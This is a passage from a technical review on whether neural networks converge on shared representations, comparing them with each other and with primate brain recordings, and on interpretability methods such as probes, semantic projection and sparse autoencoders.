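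The last row shows the weakest agreement. Because 99.9% of all pairs of pictures come from different classes, the low figure mostly reflects distances between individual pictures of different things, such as a dog and a teapot. Averaging the picture vectors within each class, and likewise the caption vectors, removes much of this disagreement. In one comparison of 5,000 pictures, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.55 for individual pictures and captions, and 0.79 for class averages. An odd background in one photograph or an odd phrase in one caption moves a single point but hardly affects an average. Class averages may also be a fairer comparison for a question about concepts, since the concept "dog" is not any particular picture of a dog.

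CKA is higher than RSA in the table because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each network, RSA rose from 0.55 to 0.75. The discarded directions were similar in two networks that received the same kind of input, so they weren't just noise. A high CKA between a vision network and a language model can therefore come from a few broad contrasts that they share.

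### Translation without paired examples

If two spaces share enough structure, we should be able to work out which points correspond without seeing any matched pairs, much as one could fit an unlabelled map of Europe onto a labelled one by its shape. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) did this for pictures and text in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, and their result is the best new evidence for convergence.

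Their method, called GeoWarP, uses no real pairs or labels. It first sorts each network's vectors into 30 clusters, then matches the clusters of one network to those of the other to maximise the CKA between the two sets of cluster averages. After repeating this 30 times on different samples, it uses the combined result to guess which individual items belong together. Finally, it alternates between finding the best rotation for the current guesses and using that rotation to improve them.

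Schnaus and colleagues measured success by the share of candidates that ended up closer to an item than its true match was. Random matching gives 0.5, and a perfect translation gives 0. For pairs of text encoders, an earlier method called mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003, and GeoWarP scored 0 to four decimal places. Another method, vec2vec, averaged 0.41 on the same encoders, so a translation can fail because of the method, and failure doesn't prove that two spaces differ.

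Translating between pictures and captions worked less well, with an average score of 0.154 across 21 pairs of networks, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better. A translation that always found the right one of $C$ equal-sized groups but guessed within it would score $1/(2C)$, so 0.154 is about the score for knowing which of three such groups each item belongs to. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pictures and captions, scored 0.0006. When the pictures and captions came from two different collections, so that no true pairs were hidden among them, the average score rose to 0.236, but the translation still worked for most networks.

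Even a coarse translation can be useful. Schnaus and colleagues moved image vectors into the text space and chose the nearest class name, which was right for 47% of the pictures in a collection with ten classes. For one pair of networks the figure was 80%. The rotation in GeoWarP preserves all distances, so it could find such matches only if the distances between large groups were similar in both spaces. Pairs of networks with higher CKA were easier to translate between, and across pairs from medicine, chemistry, astronomy and other fields, CKA explained 69% of the variation in success. Nobody can yet tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough for this to work, which limits the method's use for interpreting a space whose concepts are unknown.

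### Convergence on what?

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that independently trained embeddings of text, images, sound and human brain activity share an underlying geometry. One experiment they cite, by Aho and colleagues, simulates how a child might learn words. The researchers gave a simulated learner links between words and objects, then showed it two new words and two new pictures. It chose the pairing that made the similarities among the words best fit the similarities among the pictures. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known links and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it learned words in the order children do than in a random order.

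Ramidi and Scharp nevertheless reject the Platonic conclusion. The shared geometry could come from the algorithms that make embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers haven't agreed on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

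Even if networks converge, they may not converge on the way people organise concepts. In the experiment by Studdiford and colleagues, some weaker models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, so researchers have to measure directly how well a model matches people.

### Shared neighbours or only shared categories

Gröger and colleagues find that networks share local neighbourhoods, and Koepke and colleagues find that they share only coarse structure, but their results on neighbours largely agree. Gröger and colleagues looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, which is the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement at this same 1% scale in galleries of any size. "Local" means close compared with the other items in the test, so when the test has only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may share only a broad feature with it, such as having wheels.

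The two groups disagree about the overall layout. Gröger and colleagues found little sign that it converges as models grow, but they used short captions and compared individual pictures. With long captions or class averages, vision and language models agree fairly well on the broad layout, and GeoWarP depends on that agreement. Nobody has yet shown that this agreement keeps growing as networks become more capable and captions improve with them.

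Vision and language models therefore share broad groups and, roughly, the distances between them. An item's neighbours come from the same region in both, but the closest items in a large collection are hardly ever the same. Someone who labels a region of one model's space "vehicles" can reasonably expect other networks to have a similar region, but not if the label depends on an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions.

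## Brain recordings compared with model representations

Networks can organise concepts similarly to one another but differently from people. Brain recordings can help check this without relying on how an experimenter words a question. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks become similar because both have to extract structure from the same world. Most of the evidence comes from monkeys looking at pictures while electrodes record from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last area on the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

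### Predicting neurons from a network

*Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) describes a typical set of recordings. Two monkeys saw 5,120 pictures of objects on random backgrounds, each about 50 times for a tenth of a second. Electrodes measured activity at 256 sites in IT and in V4, an earlier visual area. A site's response to a picture was its average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

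A researcher then gives the same pictures to a network. Let $x_i$ be the vector that one layer produces for picture $i$, and $y_i$ a site's response to that picture, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda|w|^2.$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. Each site gets its own weights. If a layer has 4,096 units and there are only 2,304 pictures, some set of weights will reproduce the responses perfectly even if the vectors are random, so the test has to use new pictures. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) fits the weights on 90% of 2,560 pictures, predicts the responses to the other 10%, and correlates the predictions with the real responses, repeating this ten times.

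Neurons don't respond identically each time the same picture appears, so these correlations have a noise ceiling too. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) estimates this limit by checking how well the responses from half of the showings match those from the other half. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network's predictions for neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, had an average correlation of 0.56 with the measured activity, and a perfect predictor would have reached 0.851. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.66, and squaring that gives the share of predictable variance that the network explains, about 43%. Researchers report both kinds of number, and the unsquared ratio is higher whenever the network falls short of the ceiling.

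### What a good score leaves open

A good score means that a weighted sum of the network's units tracks a site's activity on new pictures. The distances between pictures can still be very different in the network and the brain, because the weights are as flexible as those that Avitan and Golan fitted to people's choices. The regression also ignores anything in the network that doesn't help predict activity at any site.

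In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared how well nine network designs predicted brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. After training and fitting, all nine did well, so a good score can't single out one design. Gokce and Schrimpf found that two families of image network predicted neurons' responses well without any training, so some of the score doesn't come from learning.

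A low score is also ambiguous. The noise correction accounts for neurons that respond inconsistently, but not for errors in estimating the weights. A network with exactly the right dimensions could still fall short of a perfect score when researchers fit thousands of weights per site using a few thousand pictures.

### The plateau in vision

For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend stopped. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for such predictions, the best scores rose until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly and explained about half of the variance in IT. The scores fell among more accurate networks.

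Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT only as well as a small network from 2019. The researchers also compared the pixels that most affected each network's decision with the parts of a picture that people had marked, in an online game, as helpful for recognising the object. A network trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it matched best, capturing about half of the variance in people's marks. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which may explain the reversal.

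The plateau is better established than the decline. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, and those networks differ in design, training data and much else. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions and found that the scores levelled off. Their fitted curves for neurons and for behaviour are

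$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. At $10^{20}$ operations the formulas give 0.44 for neurons and 0.47 for behaviour, and at $10^{25}$ they give 0.47 and 0.73. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore predict that larger networks will approach perfect agreement in behaviour. But that is a long extrapolation, because halving the remaining disagreement takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

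Gokce and Schrimpf's score is a correlation divided by its maximum and averaged over several visual areas, so the limit of 0.48 does not mean that networks explain half of the variance in IT. A correlation of 0.48 corresponds to about 23% of the predictable variance.

When Linsley's group trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked, the networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex significantly better. This suggests that the IT activity networks fail to predict isn't all due to too few pictures or the limits of linear regression.

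### A shared core and the reverse test

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined what the network dimensions that predict brain activity have in common. They took hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs and training tasks, and measured how often each one recurred in other networks. The dimensions that recurred most also best matched human brain scans. They also reported that reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

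*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison of 162 networks. Networks with more widely shared dimensions predicted monkey IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks. They also better predicted people's judgments about triplets of objects. However, the more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted only 42% of those judgments, compared with 33% for guessing.

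Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the regression to predict each network unit from neurons recorded in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. These predictions were less accurate than predictions of neurons from network units. Predictions from one monkey's IT to another's were equally good in both directions, so the method itself doesn't cause the asymmetry. Muzellec and Kar conclude that networks contain "unique" units with no counterpart in IT, as well as "common" units shared with IT.

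That can be true even if the core has fewer than ten dimensions. Suppose a brain area represents objects along three dimensions, each with a variance of 100, and a network has the same three plus 100 of its own, each with a variance of 1. Each of the network's dimensions has its own unit.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Brain dimensions predictable from the network | 3 of 3 |
| Network dimensions predictable from the brain | 3 of 103 |
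| Share of the network's total variance predictable from the brain | 75% |
| CKA between brain and network, with many items | 0.998 |

The forward test gives a perfect result, but the reverse test fails for 97% of the units. This difference barely affects CKA, which squares the variances, so the shared dimensions count 10,000 times as much as the others. Deleting all 100 extra dimensions would raise CKA by only 0.002. RSA behaves similarly.

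The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) reconciles the two findings this way in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, and the explanation also holds with more realistic numbers. He cites recordings from mouse V1 in which the variance of the $N$th strongest dimension is roughly proportional to $1/N$. In a network with 1,000 dimensions that follow this pattern, the first ten hold only 39% of the variance, but the CKA between the full network and a copy with just those ten is 0.97. So if the shared dimensions are also the strongest ones, as Mineault thinks, we should expect Chen and Bonner's result even if the discarded dimensions hold most of the variance.

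It is less clear that the brain lacks the extra dimensions. Gokce and Schrimpf's IT data come from 168 recorded sites, so linear predictions from them can vary in at most 168 dimensions, however many the whole area has. The test between monkeys doesn't solve this problem, because it compares one small sample of neurons with another. In *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) report that brain responses to natural images vary along thousands of dimensions. Some of the "unique" units might therefore match neurons that nobody recorded.

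Some evidence suggests that the extra dimensions matter less for recognising objects. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that the network units that IT predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. Mineault adds that networks trained to resist deceptive changes to pictures do better on the reverse test. Perhaps ordinary training gives networks many fragile features that brains don't use.

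### Sentences with the roles swapped

Sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning are a harder test for language models. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences in six families. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) One family starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and its other sentences add, remove, replace or swap parts. Thirty people read each sentence four times in a brain scanner.

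Fodor and colleagues compared tables of similarities, which did not require fitting any weights. They focused on the 918 pairs of sentences from the same family, because almost any model can tell a sentence about a cameraman from one about something else. They also asked 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with activity in the brain's language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
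|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Vectors from five language models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4's own ratings | | 0.838 |

Averaging the word vectors gives "the director brought the equipment to the cameraman" the same vector as the original sentence. Brain responses to swapped sentences were less alike than these identical vectors, which is why the first correlation is negative. The language models were only partly better. The last two models in the brain column, which label roles explicitly, did best. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) also report that human similarity judgments contrast with how four language models represent who did what to whom.

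The brain results are hard to interpret because people's own ratings of meaning had a correlation of about zero with the brain activity. The ratings were reliable, since two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly (0.954). If the scans had mainly captured what the sentences meant, the ratings should have matched them at least as well as the graph model did. The graph model also matched activity in the visual cortex better than activity in the language areas, which suggests that some of its success came from how the sentences looked. Fodor and colleagues got the same ranking of models after controlling for visual similarity and sentence length, so appearance can't explain everything. Still, a correlation of 0.070 leaves nearly all of the pattern of brain activity unexplained.

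The ratings are better evidence. The models' vectors made swapped sentences too similar, but GPT-4's own ratings of the sentences matched people's very well. Fodor and colleagues accept that language models can work out who did what to whom, but they found that a single sentence vector doesn't reflect this the way people's judgments do. Comparing two such vectors could therefore miss a distinction that a model makes easily when prompted.

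### Are the brain-like parts the ones that do the work?

None of these comparisons tests whether the matching part of a network affects what the network does. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* by removing attention heads from language models. These components bring information from earlier words to the current one, giving some words more weight than others. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 of them.

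The human data came from an experiment that recruited 25 adults, who saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain waves (EEG) while a camera tracked their eyes. Pinier and colleagues averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after each glance at an icon. They then computed how much the responses to the eight patterns differed, which gave 28 numbers, one for each pair of patterns. Seventeen language models did the same task with words or symbols in place of icons.

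Pinier and colleagues gave each head three scores. The first was the correlation between its 28 differences and the human ones. The second measured how consistently the head represented the eight patterns across English words, German words and symbols. For the third, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, replaced the head's output with its output from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

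Similarity to the EEG was almost unrelated to this effect on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017. Pinier and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest scores, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number at random.

| Score that set the order of removal | Largest loss beyond random removal | Heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
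| Effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to the EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the EEG-like heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they contribute to the task, but they are a poor guide to what it depends on. One example is a group that Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, which give most weight to the symbol that occurs only once. They followed the pattern of people's gaze in all 17 models, but removing them did less damage than removing random heads. People may have looked at the odd symbol because it is also the answer in five of the eight patterns.

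The EEG score is probably too noisy to show that brain-like heads in general contribute little to the model. Correlations between unrelated sets of 28 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so about two of 5,120 independent heads would exceed 0.6 by chance. Novelty heads made up 44% of the 20 most EEG-like heads in an average model and 47% of all heads, so the makeup of the top-scoring heads also looks close to random. Noise in the ranking would make any link between brain-likeness and function look weaker. Pinier and colleagues also point out that other heads may take over when one is removed, and they cite two studies that did link brain alignment to function. In one, units that responded selectively to language were more brain-like than random units and were important to the model. In the other, language models trained to align poorly with brains became worse at other tasks.

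### The 2026 debate

In November 2026, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they argued over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. A lot of money depends on the answer. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that have released or started building large networks trained on brain data this year.

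Mineault starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and argues that "the default is convergence". He doesn't think the hypothesis holds so exactly that neuroscientists could wait for better AI and study that instead, and he cites the plateau and the reverse test as evidence against it. But if learning from the same world pushes capable systems towards the same representation, he argues, any remaining difference must have a cause. That difference could reveal the constraints under which brains work, or why they are so robust.

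Networks with different designs share a core of representational structure with one another and with brains, which fits a tendency to converge. But after a decade of progress, much of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) remains unexplained, and the networks that improved most at recognising objects stopped improving as models of IT. Given this evidence, it isn't obvious why convergence should be treated as the default and divergence as the exception.

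The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that the body shapes what the brain does, and that models need feedback, biomechanics and modularity to capture this. If so, a brain that controls a moving animal should differ from a network that labels photographs, even if both learned from the same scenes. The IT recordings can hardly test this, because the monkeys only looked at pictures flashed for a tenth of a second, conditions that suit an image classifier unusually well.

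Networks can help to explain brains even if the two never converge. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes that researchers alter and study AI models as model organisms, although nobody built them to explain the brain. For example, Linsley and colleagues retrained networks, which tested a possible reason why networks predict IT poorly.

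## Methods that break a representation into nameable features

A regression can predict neurons' activity from a network's units even if nobody knows what the units represent. To find out which properties a network represents, researchers try to break its vectors into features they can name. With some methods, researchers choose a concept and look for it in the vectors, so they can find only what they thought to look for. Other methods start from the vectors and can find unfamiliar features, but researchers then have to work out what those features are.

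### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property off a network's vectors. Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 sentences as being about animals or not, and records the network's vector $h$ for each sentence. Training looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the animal sentences and close to 0 for the rest. The result is a direction, $w$, and a score for how well it classifies new sentences. The method assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of sentence. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, treats a successful probe as some evidence that the representation encodes the property.

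A probe's success is only some evidence that the representation encodes a concept, because the probe can learn part of the classification itself. Like the regressions on neurons, it has so many weights that it needs testing on new examples. Even then, it may succeed by having memorised which words are animal words, since the same words appear in the new sentences.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect such memorising. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe gets 95% of the real labels right. If it also gets 93% of the random ones right, it has mainly shown that it can memorise. If it gets only 60% of the random ones right, the vectors must make the real property easy to read.

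Even with a control task, a probe trained to detect animals may find a direction that stands for pets if most of the animal sentences in its training set are about pets. The network may also never use the information that the probe finds, and only an experiment that changes the network can test whether it does.

### Semantic projection

Semantic projection needs even less human input, because two opposite words define the direction. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, draw a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and find each animal's position along it:

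$$s(x) = \frac{x\cdot(\text{large}-\text{small})}{|\text{large}-\text{small}|}.$$

Suppose "small" is at (1, 2) and "large" is at (4, 6) in an invented two-dimensional space. The difference from "small" to "large" is (3, 4), which has length 5. If "horse" is at (6, 3), its position along that direction is $(6\times3+3\times4)/5 = 6$.

| | Vector | Position on the size line |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (2, 1) | 2 |
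| horse | (6, 3) | 6 |
| tiger | (2, 6) | 6 |
| elephant | (7, 6) | 9 |

The horse and the tiger have the same position on the size line, although they are 5 apart in the full space and the horse is only 3.2 from the elephant. A line for danger would order the same animals differently. The same vectors can therefore give different similarities in different contexts, as in the odd-one-out task.

Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. For each combination, 25 people rated the items from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the ratings and the projected positions was 0.47, or 0.52 after allowing for disagreement between raters. The highest correlation was 0.94, for how male or female first names are, and the lowest was slightly negative, for how expensive cities are. The method also gave uneven results for the 34 animals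 tested.

| Property of animals | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 |
| Size | 0.67 |
| Danger | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0.36 |
| Intelligence | 0.08 |
| Weight | 0.07 |
| Loudness | −0.08 |

The method works for size but not for weight, which is odd because large animals are generally heavy. The vectors evidently contain much of the relevant information, so the problem is probably the direction. Words such as "light" and "heavy" have other meanings, and the direction between their vectors may mostly reflect those.

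Both ends of the line are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected the animals and other items onto the words for only one end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. Opposites like "large" and "small" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors share a lot that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one vector from the other removes it.

To depend less on single words, Grand and colleagues used three words for each end and averaged the nine lines between them. On average, one line had a cosine of 0.53 with the average of the other eight. Many of the lines share a word, as "large − small" and "large − tiny" do, so even six unrelated vectors of equal length would give a cosine of about 0.43. The direction therefore depends heavily on the researcher's choice of words, so a low correlation with human ratings isn't good evidence that the property is missing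 from the vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and no list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

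The first step turns the vector $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths. The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The second step multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. In its original form, training minimises

$$|h-\hat h|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i,$$

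where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest strengths. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the dictionary had 16,384 directions and each vector could use 64 of them.

The method assumes that features are directions, that only a few are present at a time, and that they add together in amounts that are never negative. It uses more directions than the representation has dimensions to account for superposition. The embeddings fitted to people's odd-one-out choices make much the same assumptions, so the methods could be part of the reason that features in people and networks look similar.

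Each feature is initially identified only by a number in a list. Usually a language model reads passages that strongly activate the feature and writes a description of it. Another model then uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

A feature can score well without reflecting anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic descriptions. Text contains patterns, such as repeated words, and even a random network preserves some of them. Any count of interpretable features therefore needs to be compared with the count from an untrained network.

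### Does a second run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that training an autoencoder again from a different random start often produces a different dictionary. If a dictionary listed the features that a network really uses, both runs should produce the same list. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders depended on the random start more than those with the original penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the space, rather than as exactly the features the network uses.

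Gerasimov and colleagues got a more favourable figure from 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

The cosine threshold is generous, since it counts two directions as a match even if they are 45 degrees apart. Such matches can't arise by chance in a space this large, but two directions that barely meet the threshold could respond to noticeably different passages. The two studies also used different networks and dictionaries of very different sizes, so their percentages don't contradict each other.

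Feature stability depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that longer training made features more stable when each vector could use 64 or 128 of them. With 256, stability stayed near zero regardless of training length, possibly because an autoencoder that can combine more features has more ways to write the same vector. Stability can also be estimated from a single run. A ranking based on six statistics from one run, including how closely other features in the dictionary crowd a feature's direction, placed a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

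Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less than half as often. Deleting the stable features did much more harm to both the reconstruction of the vectors and the prediction of the next word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, so many unstable features probably respond to fragments of spelling.

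Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable directions change between runs while the subspace containing them stays much the same. This would be the same problem that raw coordinates have, because many sets of axes can describe one subspace. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on another, which supports the idea. However, the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. It would therefore contain about 60% of the squared length of any unrelated direction by chance, so only overlap above that level is evidence that runs share a subspace.

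Several groups have tried to make the dictionaries more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It then reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training that also makes separate runs agree more. The paper also reports that an earlier remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, seemed stable only because its runs shared the same starting values. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of reproducibility unless the runs started independently.

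### Splitting, absorption and the comparison with probes

The sparsity penalty can distort a concept. Suppose a network represents "animal" by a direction $a$ and the special properties of dogs by a perpendicular direction $d$, both of length 1, so that a sentence about a dog has the vector $a + d$. An autoencoder with separate features for $a$ and $d$ needs a strength of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature along $a + d$ reconstructs the vector just as exactly with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of only $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes being an animal, and the "animal" feature does not activate for dogs.

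Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who reads the strongest examples of the "animal" feature sees horses, cats and whales, and has no reason to suspect that dogs are missing.

A larger dictionary can give more animals their own feature, so a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrow ones. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that features vary with dictionary size, and argued that they aren't the natural units of a network. This makes it hard to say how many concepts a network shares with people, because the number found in the network depends partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chooses.

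A probe avoids absorption because it can use $a$ directly, so it will classify dogs correctly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on many labelled datasets. The autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. This isn't very surprising, because a probe has access to everything in the original vector, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

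The result is a good reason to use a probe when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. It provides less evidence about the search for concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is the main reason to train an autoencoder and is much harder to score.

### Features on circles and curves

Some properties don't fit on a single direction. If the days of the week lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day can be about 51 degrees (360/7) from the next, so "two days later" is always a turn of about 103 degrees.

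According to Foom, a magazine that covers AI research, researchers have noticed since at least 2021 that networks' vectors can form loops, helices and other curved shapes when projected into three dimensions. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues looked for such shapes systematically in 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models, grouped similar dictionary directions, and examined the vectors that each group reconstructed. In one group, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, and in another, the months did.

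A circle in a two-dimensional plot could be an artefact of the projection. Seven unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, and projecting them onto a plane may well arrange them in a rough ring. Their order around the ring would be arbitrary, though, and there are 360 possible orders if rotations and mirror images count as the same. The correct order is therefore unlikely to appear by chance, at least for a concept that the researchers chose in advance.

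Seeing the days of the week in the right order around a circle doesn't prove that they lie on a flat circle. If the similarity of two days falls with the number of days between them, the two directions of greatest variation always show a circle, even if the points also vary in other directions. Seven points can vary in up to six dimensions, and if they varied equally in all six, a flat picture would contain only a third of the variation. Researchers should therefore report what share their picture contains. Engels and colleagues also used statistical tests to check that a two-dimensional feature wasn't two independent one-dimensional features. Their strongest evidence came from moving a model's vector to another position on the circle, which changed the model's answers to questions like "what is two days from Monday?" accordingly.

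Continuous quantities can lie on curves. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text, which helps it predict where the line will break. The counts lie along a curved path in a space of about six dimensions. If the path curves suitably, a weighted sum of the coordinates can peak at almost any chosen count. Along a straight line, the sum could only rise or fall steadily, so it couldn't peak at a middle count such as 40.

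Foom reports that recent findings reconcile such shapes with the separate directions that sparse autoencoders assume. An autoencoder can cover a curve with a series of features, each active over one stretch of it. Nothing determines where one stretch ends and the next begins, so two runs may divide the same curve differently. A feature that a researcher labels "about 40 characters" therefore covers an arbitrary part of a longer curve. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues, who expect concepts with several dimensions to have several equally valid sets of features.

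### Comparing networks concept by concept

A single similarity score such as CKA doesn't show which features two networks share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare networks one concept at a time, and distinguishes two goals that earlier work often treated as one. *Translation* means that one network's feature strengths can reconstruct the other network's vector for the same picture. *Concept consistency* means that the feature with a given number has the same strength in both networks.

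If $\psi_i$ is the step that turns network $i$'s vector $x_i$ into feature strengths, and $\psi_j^{-1}$ is the step that turns strengths into a vector for network $j$, training for translation minimises

$$|\psi_j^{-1}(\psi_i(x_i)) - x_j|^2,$$

while training for concept consistency minimises

$$|\psi_i(x_i) - \psi_j(x_j)|^2.$$

Vectors can translate between two networks even when their autoencoders use different features for the same concept. Suppose one autoencoder represents "dog" with feature 5 and the other with feature 9. If the second autoencoder's dictionary also stores a copy of its dog direction at number 5, the first network's vectors translate perfectly, but a picture of a dog still activates different features in the two networks.

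Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders on three image networks, including DINOv2, with different combinations of goals. They scored the results by averaging several tests, such as whether a classifier built from one network's features still works with another's. A score of zero means failure, and a score near 1 is very good.

| What training rewarded, besides reconstruction | Translation | Concept consistency |
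|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, only for the overall distribution of pictures | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus exact matches for 1 picture in 100 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Achieving either goal did not also achieve the other. Matching the overall distributions did not work without information about which vectors belonged to the same picture, but a few matched pictures were enough to fix this. GeoWarP translated roughly between pictures and text without any pairs, so the failure may be due to this way of training.

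The crosscoder, a popular method, adds up the feature strengths from all the networks to make a joint list. It scored 0.79 for concept consistency on that list but 0.00 when each network produced its own list, so the joint score overstated the method's consistency.

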